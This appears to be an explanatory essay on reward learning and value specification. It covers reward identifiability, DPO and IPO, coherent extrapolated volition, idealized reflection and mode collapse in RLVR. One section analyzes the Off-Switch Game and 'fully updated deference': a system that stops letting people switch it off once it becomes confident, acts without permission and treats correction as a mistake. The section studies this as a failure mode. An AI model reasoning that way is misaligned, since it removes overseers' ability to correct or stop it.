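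A new kind of evidence can distinguish reward functions that more of the same evidence can't. Call the traveler's rewards a for London to York, b for York to Edinburgh and d for the direct journey. If the traveler makes larger mistakes less often, choices with γ = 0.9 show that a + 0.9b − d = 1. If the same traveler were more patient, with γ = 0.95, their choices would show that a + 0.95b − d is 1.5 if the first reward function is correct, or −3.5 if the second is. Subtracting the first equation from the new one gives b = 10 or b = −90 respectively, which identifies the correct function. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to both a and d, which doesn't affect any choice of route.

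### When the best-fitting score is infinite

When a reward function is learned from comparisons, there may be no best fit. If seven out of ten annotators prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when A scores 0.85 more than B. If all ten prefer A, a perfect fit requires a predicted probability of 1, which no finite difference in score gives. A difference of 5 gives 99.3 percent and a difference of 10 gives 99.995 percent, so a larger difference always fits better.

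Annotators can all agree even when the wider population doesn't. If 80 percent of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it about half the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that a small sample can make it look as if A always wins when it doesn't. Disagreement in the data keeps the scores finite. For example, in a Condorcet cycle with one vote on each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

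An infinite difference still shows which response people prefer, so it does no harm if the system only has to pick the better of the two. It does harm when training weighs the score against something else, such as a penalty for departing from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has this problem. It treats the following quantity, multiplied by a positive number β, as the difference between the scores of A and B:

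h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

Here π(A) is the probability the trained model gives A, and π_ref(A) is the reference model's probability. If h has to be infinite, the trained model must stop producing B altogether. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that this happens whatever the value of β, even though a larger β is meant to keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

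A separate reward model reduces the problem in practice, because training doesn't usually push its scores to extremes. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO loses an important source of regularization, a term or limit that discourages extreme solutions, by removing that model. A designer could, for example, subtract 0.01 times the square of the score difference from the measure of fit. The best difference for a single unanimous comparison would then be about 2.8, or about 4.7 with 0.001 instead of 0.01. Both penalties give exactly one optimum, but the designer's choice between them determines how large the difference is.

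Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives training a finite goal. For each comparison in which A beats B, it minimizes (h − 1/(2τ))². Here h is the natural log of the factor by which the odds of A against B differ from those in the reference model, and τ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference model. If τ = 0.1 and every annotator prefers A, the best value of h is 5, so the odds become about 148 times what they were in the reference model. If only 80 percent prefer A, the best value is 3 and the odds become about 20 times what they were.

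IPO sets the same goal for every pair that annotators compare once, whether one response is slightly better or far better than the other. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes it for pushing too hard on close pairs and too little on clear ones. IPO also controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from where it started, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out.

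### Acting on several possible rewards

Most reward-learning methods pick one of the reward functions that fit the data and treat it as correct. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that this choice is arbitrary and that the methods don't estimate how large a loss it could cause. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit.

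In Lazzati and Metelli's simulation, a program has to estimate how much more a person values one way of driving than another, based on which objects the car passes. The true answer is 0.39. The reward functions that fit six pieces of feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The program chooses the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice among those reward functions could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't even establish which way of driving the person prefers. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback when the largest possible error is too high, and accepting weaker guarantees if no more is available.

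An assistant could also average over the reward functions or ask the person. Suppose a family cares mainly about either comfort or price, and the assistant assigns a probability of 90 percent to comfort and 10 percent to price.

| Plan | Score if comfort matters | Score if price matters | Largest loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Train | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Coach | 2 | 9 | 8 | 2.7 |

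An assistant that plans for the worst case books the train, and one that averages books the flight. If the assistant asks, it can book the flight or the coach depending on the answer, with an expected score of 9.9. Asking is therefore better than averaging if the family would count the trouble of being asked as less than 0.9 points.

Averaging requires probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli assume that none are available, so they plan for the worst case. But the worst case can depend on a far-fetched reward function that happens to fit the data. Both methods also need a common scale. If the data don't fix the scale, the assistant could multiply all the scores in the price column by 20, which would make the coach best by either method. A designer who adds up different people's utilities has the same problem.

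None of the three methods works if the assistant makes no assumptions about human error. A reward function and its opposite then fit the family's behavior equally well, and if the assistant gives them equal probability, every plan has an average reward of zero. Asking the family doesn't help either, because the answer "we prefer the train" is also behavior, and a family that hated trains but always acted against its preferences would give the same answer.

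### Why a system might defer, and when it would stop

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a system a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) makes this argument. Suppose a system is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be less than the value of acting or of switching off.

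For example, if the action has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −40, acting is worth 5 on average, while waiting for the person to decide is worth 9 if they always decide correctly. Waiting remains better as long as they make the wrong decision less than about 31 percent of the time.

The objection is that this reason to wait disappears as the system learns. Once the chance of harm has fallen to 1 percent, acting is worth 9.5 and waiting for a person who is never wrong is worth 9.9. If the person is wrong 5 percent of the time, waiting is worth only about 9.4, so the system acts without permission. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It can arise even if the system is still uncertain. If several reward functions fit all the evidence and the person's decision can't help to separate them, the system gains nothing by waiting,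 so it can average over them and act.

A system that has learned everything relevant no longer needs correction if the true reward function was among those it considered and its model of human error was accurate. If either condition fails, the system can become confident in a wrong answer and treat a person's attempt to stop it as a mistake. It would then stop deferring when people most needed to switch it off. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2017 showing that a wrong model of the human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

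A system that minimized its largest possible loss would defer for longer. With the same figures and a person who is wrong 5 percent of the time, acting could fall 40 short of the best choice, while waiting could fall 2 short on average. The comparison doesn't change if the chance of harm drops to one in a million, as long as the system hasn't ruled the harm out. But it would also keep asking about harms that nobody takes seriously, and it would still ignore a harm that its designers had left off the list.

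## Whether idealized reflection leads to one answer

A system that learns from people's behavior has to separate their goals from their mistakes. Some researchers would instead aim it at what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and had as much time to think as they liked. This target has a single answer only if reflection reaches the same conclusion however people go about it.

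The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much larger changes, in which people would know more, think faster, be closer to the people they wish to be, and have spent longer growing up together.

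Yudkowsky didn't assume that the results would be tidy, and he used three terms for the ways in which they might not be:

- Spread is unpredictability. For example, someone might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might not want the banana if they got it, but complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would agree at once, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

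Idealized reflection could lead a person with a lot of spread to several different answers. A muddled person may have no answer, because they would prefer whichever outcome they didn't get. Even if there is only one answer, it may be too distant for people to recognize as their own.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the system acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. For example, there might be an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping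 anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdrew this rule. He worried that if every change required broad agreement, people could never replace a poor starting procedure with a much better one. He came to see CEV mainly as a way of asking people what procedure they would want instead. He also left open whether different reasonable starting definitions would all lead to the same final one, or to several, each of which would be chosen again if it were used to make the choice.

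The result can also depend on whether people's views are combined before or after reflection. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* points out that people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further one extrapolates them, and suggests combining them first. Suppose reflection strengthens any leaning a person or group already has. Alice favors a garden over a workshop by 90 to 10, while Bob and Carol each favor the workshop by 55 to 45. If the system averages their views first, the garden leads by 60 to 40, and reflection makes that lead decisive. If each person reflects first, Bob and Carol become firm supporters of the workshop, and it wins by two to one.

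Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, tried to make such a target mathematically precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a procedure for working it out. Christiano gave what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that wouldn't obviously have terrible results, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He proposed writing a program that would calculate the value of any outcome if it ran for an extremely long time. *Indirect decision theory* more simply defines an outcome's utility as how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

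A program that finishes and doesn't use chance has exactly one output, so a definition like this can guarantee a unique answer. But another designer could write an equally reasonable program with a different output. The uniqueness then comes from a detail the designer happened to choose, as it does when a small penalty turns a plateau into a peak.

### Why the order of experiences matters

Philosophers had already proposed similar definitions of what is good for one person. In Peter Railton's 1986 full-information theory, your good is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want your actual self to want. Philosophers also call such theories ideal-advisor theories, because the informed version of you acts as an advisor.

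David Sobel objected in 1994 that an advisor can't compare lives without knowing what each is like from the inside, and that living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has spent years in a big city can't find out what it is like to grow up in an isolated religious community and never know anything else. Someone who lived the two lives in the opposite order might find out, and might rank them differently. The advisor could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone could take in so many lives at once and judge them from a single, stable point of view.

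Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that information changes the person who receives it. Different experiences, or the same ones in a different order, could produce advisors with different characters who give different advice. Choosing between them requires a view about what a good advisor is like, which is already a judgment about what matters. Ten formative experiences can occur in more than 3.6 million orders. Nearly all of these may lead to the same advice, but if any two lead to different advice, the theory no longer has a unique answer.

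### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed a broader version of this worry in 2021. It concerns the view that something is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it, and not because of moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. The argument has three main premises:

1. People don't have a finished set of values that a procedure could simply uncover, so the procedure partly creates the answer.
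2. There are many plausible procedures, and they may give different verdicts.
3. There is no neutral way to choose among the procedures.

If all three are true, "what you would want on reflection" doesn't pick out one answer.

Carlsmith supports the claim about unfinished values by contrasting humans with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written at a specific place in its code. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check that its goal hadn't changed. Humans have no similar written goal to check, though Carlsmith accepts that some would dispute this.

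*The self-unalignment problem* describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, and a mechanism that turns those goals into decisions. An assistant could follow the decisions or try to serve the parts, and either could go badly. An assistant that follows the decisions might respond to a request for more productivity by making the person stop caring about friends and sport. An assistant that serves the parts might, when asked to plan a couple's holiday, infer that one partner secretly wants to leave and book somewhere horrible to hasten the breakup. The difficulties of combining several people's preferences can therefore arise within one person.

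To show how verdicts could differ, Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. A procedure that gives people all information would include the novel, while one that protects their present character would leave it out. More extreme idealization makes the verdict harder to judge. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something no human can understand. This version warns the ordinary Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake.

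The claim that no neutral choice exists needs the most defense. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure.

| Basis for choosing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The facts alone | They don't settle what to want for its own sake |
| The person's present attitudes | People can be torn or mistaken about procedures too |
| The person's idealized attitudes | Idealizing them already requires a procedure |

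Someone who mistakes petrol for gin can correct the error by learning the facts, but facts don't determine how much weight a person should give to simple principles when these conflict with strong intuitions. Physicists can find out which balance between the two leads to accurate predictions. If there are no independent moral facts, ethics has no comparable test.

Using present attitudes means giving some of them authority over the rest. Suppose a woman wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Yudkowsky's procedure would give priority to the wish, but both are desires, and we need an argument for why a desire about a desire should take priority. Some people might also favor a procedure that locked in their current beliefs before they learned anything new.

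Letting the idealized person choose the idealization procedure rules out very few procedures. Someone who could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips could probably also make that person grateful for it. The brainwashing would then qualify, because the person it produced would approve of it.

There may not even be a best procedure for reflection. If ten copies of you could think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a billion years and check the first group's work. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number. The problem resembles the bottle of wine that improves forever, except that here the lack of a best option might do no harm. If the verdict settles after some amount of thought, any later stopping point gives the same answer, but if it keeps changing, the answer depends on when the thinking stops.

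Carlsmith's argument doesn't prove that idealized selves disagree. He allows that a wide range of idealization procedures might lead to the same verdict, and that some vagueness might be as harmless as the vagueness of the word "bald".

Christiano replied that idealization is still useful as a guide, even if it doesn't work as a definition of what is good. People who are busy avoiding disaster could defer to a version of themselves with more time and safety, who could work out how to take the next step. They would proceed in small steps, with the version of them at each step endorsing the next, rather than choose any procedure that endorses itself. Carlsmith called this a reasonable kind of idealization to defer to.

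Small steps prevent sudden brainwashing, but they don't guarantee a single result. Suppose someone gives equal weight to freedom and happiness and is willing to shift the balance by one percentage point at a time. Fifty acceptable steps could leave them caring only about freedom or only about happiness, depending on the direction, though they would have rejected both results at the start. Christiano himself expected the method to lose much of its value once people had fixed the most obvious problems, and thought that even simple steps involve value judgments.

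Carlsmith concludes that no idealized self has final authority. A person can treat many possible selves as advisors, but has to decide which to trust, and partly creates their own values by deciding. He thinks this would be true even if every idealization procedure gave the same result, because a person who learned that their idealized self was a villain could still refuse to follow it. This position is coherent for someone deciding how to live, but it is less helpful to the designer of an AI system, because a system that acts on people's idealized wishes without consulting them would be deciding for them which selves to trust.

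### Two simulations of reflection

Researchers can use computers to study part of the question of how often reflection leads to different answers. They have done so for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together after the person has adjusted each in light of the other.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun published in 2021. A simulated person starts with a set of commitments, which are sentences they accept, and looks for a theory to explain them. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory by

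0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when the commitments stay close to the original ones. The person chooses the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

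In one example, a person believes that a judge must not frame an innocent man to save five hostages, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. The person also believes a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. The principle "let five die if saving them requires killing someone" fits the first two judgments but not the third. With the weights above, the person adopts the principle and gives up the third judgment. They could have kept that judgment and looked for a different principle.

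Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. When several adjustments score equally well, the model selects one at random, and Freivogel followed every possible choice. A full equilibrium has the highest available score and a theory that implies exactly the person's commitments.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
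| Those runs that had only one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs with one equilibrium each that shared it | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

Among the runs that reached a full equilibrium, 77 percent could reach only one from their starting point, and the rest could reach more than one. The person, the arguments and the weights were identical, so exact ties in the score were enough to produce different views. Freivogel excludes the runs that never reached a full equilibrium in order to judge the method by its best results. When those runs are included, only 40 percent led to exactly one, which would matter to a designer who needs an answer.

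The weights also matter. Freivogel tried four other combinations of weights, and the share of pairs that reached the same equilibrium varied from 15 percent, when faithfulness had a weight of 0.44, to 34 percent, when systematicity had a weight of 0.55. The balance between simple principles and intuitions, which Carlsmith asks about, therefore affects how often people agree as well as what they agree on.

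In a second set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In the median case, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Reflection also made views more compatible. In the first set of simulations, two people's commitments were consistent with each other in 7 percent of pairs before reflection and in 31 percent afterwards.

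Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium supports pluralism: several views can be justified, each relative to a person's starting commitments, background arguments and weights, but not every view can be. The fall from 870 to 22 supports this conclusion if one counts whole views. The support is weaker for particular questions, because in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another. A single starting point left every sentence open in this way in only 8 of 30,879 runs.

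*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model and found much less agreement. Its simulated people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers often do with thought experiments. Each case is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a model case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the person can change the model case, change the limit, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision.

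Suppose Alice and Bob both start with YYYN as their model case and accept anything that differs from it in at most one answer. Both then have the intuition that they should accept NYYY, which differs in two. Alice changes her model case to NYYN, and Bob changes his to YYYY. Both new principles cover YYYN and NYYY, but they disagree about six of the other fourteen cases, even though neither Alice nor Bob made a mistake.

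Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten. Unless the members had a lot in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Groups converged well only when their members shared a starting principle, a way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Members with more intuitions diverged more because they had more conflicts to resolve. Five yes-or-no questions allow 128 nontrivial principles, so two people choosing a principle at random would agree less than 1 percent of the time.

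The two models differ too much to compare their numbers directly. Freivogel's simulated people can survey every sentence at once, and the reward for systematic theories draws them toward a small number of views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people never reconsider a case after accepting or rejecting it. The researchers chose this rule to ensure that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes early differences permanent, so the model may exaggerate how far people would drift apart.

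Neither model includes conversation, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect would bring people closer together. But Freivogel notes that a realistic topic can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which would create many more opportunities for ties. The simulations show that careful reflection can have several end points without anyone making an error, but not how many human reflection has, because real people don't start from random views or reason about sentences with no content.

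### Does more thinking bring people together?

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that although most people already agree that health, prosperity and freedom are good, this doesn't show that further reflection would remove their remaining differences. Two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten meters, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people today may agree partly because they haven't reflected much.

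People with different values agree partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfying desires both have reason to cure diseases. But with much more advanced technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss with few desires, which the second might consider a poor life.

Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. Suppose two people start with the same view and repeatedly take steps of length 1 in random directions. After 100 steps they will typically be about 14 apart, and after 10,000 steps about 141. If both also move 1 percent of the way toward some common point before each step, their typical distance levels off at about 10. The main question is therefore whether anything draws reflective people toward the same place, and whether that pull becomes strong enough to overcome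 their remaining differences.

Moral realists have the clearest reason to expect idealized reflection to lead to one answer. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, good reasoning might lead people to them from very different starting points, as it does in mathematics. Much moral disagreement also results from disagreement about non-moral facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could correct factual errors and find arguments that no human has thought of. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider that the value of an experience may be part of the experience itself, so that anyone who has it tends to recognize that it is good.

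They accept that realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but they doubt that people would act on them. The correct view might seem strange and demanding, so people might believe it without caring, or avoid learning it. This objection is weaker against CEV than against hopes for humanity's future choices, because the system, rather than people, would act, and the idealization could include facts people would rather avoid. A designer would still have to decide whether the system follows what idealized people would judge to be good or what they would want, since these could differ.

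According to Forethought's essay, there is much less reason to expect people to agree after reflection if moral realism is false. Even two people who want to maximize total happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. Correcting factual and logical errors wouldn't settle all of these questions. People would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give their intuitions and how far to let their views move from where they began.

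Moorhouse and MacAskill find very broad convergence and almost no convergence both more plausible than the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. They think shared human preferences are too imprecise to determine detailed answers, while moral facts strong enough to unite all humans would probably influence other minds too. This reasoning depends on their standard for convergence, which is agreement on a future that achieves most of the value it could. They believe very few possible futures meet that standard. Shared preferences might still be enough for humans to agree on what to avoid.

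### Acting only on what extrapolations share

A designer could accept that people's idealized wishes differ and have the system act only on the parts they share. Arbital gives the example that nearly all people's extrapolated selves might object to being turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about what should happen instead. Carlsmith expects that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats, however much they disagreed about other things.

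How much the extrapolations agree on depends on whose are counted. In Freivogel's second set of simulations, no sentence belongs to every equilibrium, because for each sentence some equilibrium contains its negation. Those simulations included every possible starting point, and real people's starting points are much more alike. But there are billions of people. If each person's extrapolated self had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of rejecting a proposal, the chance that at least one of eight billion would reject it would be more than 99.9 percent.

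A workable rule therefore has to allow some dissent, as Yudkowsky's does, but it can still exclude every option. Suppose there are ten possible futures, and each appeals to a different tenth of humanity while everyone else rejects it. A system that prevents whatever 90 percent of people reject would have to prevent all ten. One of them may be the future in which the system does nothing, so inaction isn't automatically safe or neutral. As in bargaining, the designer has to choose a default for when people don't agree, and that choice favors whoever likes the default.

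Shared conclusions are probably most useful for preventing disasters and making early improvements. Curing disease and ending extreme poverty, for example, might be high priorities under different moral views. Forethought's essay suggests that the best future under one view could later rule out the best future under another. A system that acts only on agreement can pursue the shared priorities, but it has no instructions for choosing between those futures.

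### Improving without an end point

Perhaps the system doesn't need to know where reflection ends, as long as it can tell which changes are improvements. Suppose moral views are places on a map, and a person's reflection could end at either of two towns. The closer the person gets to a town, the better their view is by that town's standard.

If the towns are 2 miles apart and the person is 10 miles west of their midpoint, each town is about 10.05 miles away. Walking 10 miles east brings the person within 1 mile of both, so most of the improvement doesn't require a choice. If the towns are instead 20 miles apart and the person is 1 mile west of the midpoint, each town is still about 10.05 miles away, but walking east to the midpoint brings the person only 0.05 miles closer to both before they have to choose.

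With more towns, a traveler can move closer to all of them at once if they are outside the smallest region that contains every town and has no dents in its boundary. Inside that region, each step toward some towns leads away from others. If moral realism is true and reflection tracks the moral facts, humanity may be far outside the region. If reflection is a random walk, people start near the middle of the places where they might end up, and even the first step may favor some of those places over others.

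Correcting plain factual errors probably brings people closer to nearly all the points where their reflection might end. It is harder to tell whether changing their character or motivation does the same. The map is also too simple if the steps create new end points, as Sobel's and Rosati's objections suggest, or if some steps are irreversible. For example, a person who removes their attachment to their family may no longer want it back, and would then regard the change as an improvement.

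A system following local improvements would therefore have to detect when the possible end points start to diverge, before it takes a step that people can't undo. Yudkowsky proposed something similar for CEV. Where humanity's future course shows a lot of spread, he wanted the system to keep the options open and wait for people to decide.

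## What picks among answers that earn the same reward

Correct arithmetic is a simpler target than what people would want after long reflection, but even it usually lacks a unique optimum. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now the standard way to train language models to reason, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. All correct answers therefore tie, however much they differ in other ways.

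Suppose someone asks a model for a prime number between 10 and 20. Before training, the model answers 11 with probability 0.10, 13 with 0.22 and 17 with 0.18, and it gives the wrong answers 15 and 18 with 0.25 each (probabilities from an example in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman, 2026). A policy that always answers 13 has an expected reward of 1, and so does each of the infinitely many mixes of 11, 13 and 17. The reward therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these policies over another.

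### The reference model as the selection rule

Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained policy gives answer y the probability q(y) and the reference model gives it a(y), the divergence is

KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/a(y)),

where the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For a policy that always answers 13, it is log(1/0.22), or about 1.51. Training then tries to maximize

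expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ a),

where the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has exactly one optimum:

p(y) = a(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rearrange the formula to get a(y) = p(y) Z e^(−r(y)/β) and substitute this into the penalty. The expected reward cancels, and the objective becomes

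β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p).

Only the second term depends on the policy. Its divergence is zero when the policy q equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the unique optimum.

By the same formula, the odds of y over y′ are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β). If both answers earn the same reward, the multiplier is 1, so the reference model alone determines their odds. The answer 13 therefore remains 2.2 times as likely as 11 whatever β is.

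| Penalty strength | 11 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 18 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 73% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 88% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% |
| β approaching 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

As β falls toward zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. But at β = 0 there is no penalty, and every mix of correct answers is optimal again. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that some developers set β to zero.

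This single optimum resembles the one a designer creates by adding a small penalty to break a tie between equally rewarded answers. Both 11 and 13 are equally good answers as prime numbers, and 13 is the optimum only because the model gave it more often before this training began.

The optimum preserves the reference model's odds between two answers only if their rewards are exactly equal. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If a grader gave 13 a reward of 1.01 and 11 a reward of 1.00, then β = 0.001 would multiply the odds in favor of 13 by about 22,000. They also point out that weakening the penalty never makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. They conclude that the objective causes a lack of variety.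 With exact ties, though, the optimum is as varied among correct answers as the reference model, so any loss of that variety in training must have another cause.

### Why training departs from the ideal mix

One reason is that the penalty barely distinguishes the ideal mix from the alternatives. The ideal mix has a divergence of 0.69 from the reference model, compared with 1.51 for always answering 13. With β = 0.001, that difference amounts to only 0.0008 of reward, so a policy that always answers 13 scores higher than one that keeps roughly the ideal proportions but makes one mistake in a thousand answers. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, this penalty mainly discourages answers the reference model would rarely give, so it does little to stop a policy from dropping common ones.

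A model may also be unable to represent the ideal mix. Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward if the last symbol matches the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model chooses each symbol from the one just before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it writes the third. Dymetman calculated the training exactly for several values of β.

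| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The ideal mix would give about 49 percent of the probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. With a weak penalty, the trained model almost never produces them.

The model's limits explain only part of this. To be always right, a model of this kind can use at most three sequences, because the middle symbol alone has to determine the last one. But a suitable mix of 000, 111 and 222 is just as correct as 000 alone and closer to the reference model, so it scores higher on the penalized objective. The path that training took must therefore explain the fall from three sequences to one. Dymetman also found a collapse in a model that could represent the ideal mix, if the penalty was weak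 from the start. Training first with a moderate penalty and then weakening it greatly reduced the collapse.

The way gradient training updates probabilities helps to explain such paths. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a policy that stores a separate score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient training without a penalty changes each score at a rate equal to

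probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

In the prime number example, the average reward starts at 0.5. The score of 13 therefore rises at a rate of 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, and the score of 11 at 0.05. As 13 gets further ahead, it gets larger updates. If training follows this rule until 99 percent of answers are correct, the model answers 13 about 78 percent of the time, 17 about 17 percent and 11 about 4 percent. By the time 99.9 percent are correct, it answers 13 94 percent of the time.

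Chance also affects real training, because developers estimate the updates from a small sample of answers. A group of eight answers from the original model would contain no 11 about 43 percent of the time, and an answer that doesn't appear can't earn a reward. Even if two correct answers started with equal probability, one could become more likely by chance and then stay more likely.

The number of ways to reach an answer can matter too. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid to either of two end points with equal rewards, one with 35 routes to it and the other with 7. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. The agent found both end points early, but eventually went to the one with more routes almost every time.

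### How much variety models lose

Researchers often look for lost variety by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. This works because a model that makes the same attempt every time gains nothing from extra attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that RLVR often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

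Pass@k mixes variety with accuracy, so it doesn't directly show what happens to ties. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates the two by looking only at correct answers, so moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones doesn't count as a loss of variety. It calculates an effective number of distinct correct answers, e^H, where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Three equally likely answers count as 3, and two with a 90–10 split count as about 1.4. For the prime number model, the effective number falls from 2.9 at the start to 1.8 when gradient training without a penalty reaches 99 percent accuracy.

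Measurements on real models also show a decline in diversity. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared a Qwen-2.5 model before and after GRPO, using only problems where at least two of eight attempts were correct. One diversity score fell on all six mathematics benchmarks, for example from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K and from 0.42 to 0.32 on MATH-500. The result depends partly on how diversity is measured. Another training method raised the same score to 0.99 on MATH-500, but on a second diversity measure it scored 0.33, below the original model's 0.48.

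*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested frontier models on tasks with up to 355 correct solutions. Every model had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions. This shows how narrow the models' answers are, but not whether RLVR narrowed them, since a reference model's answers can already be narrow before RLVR begins.

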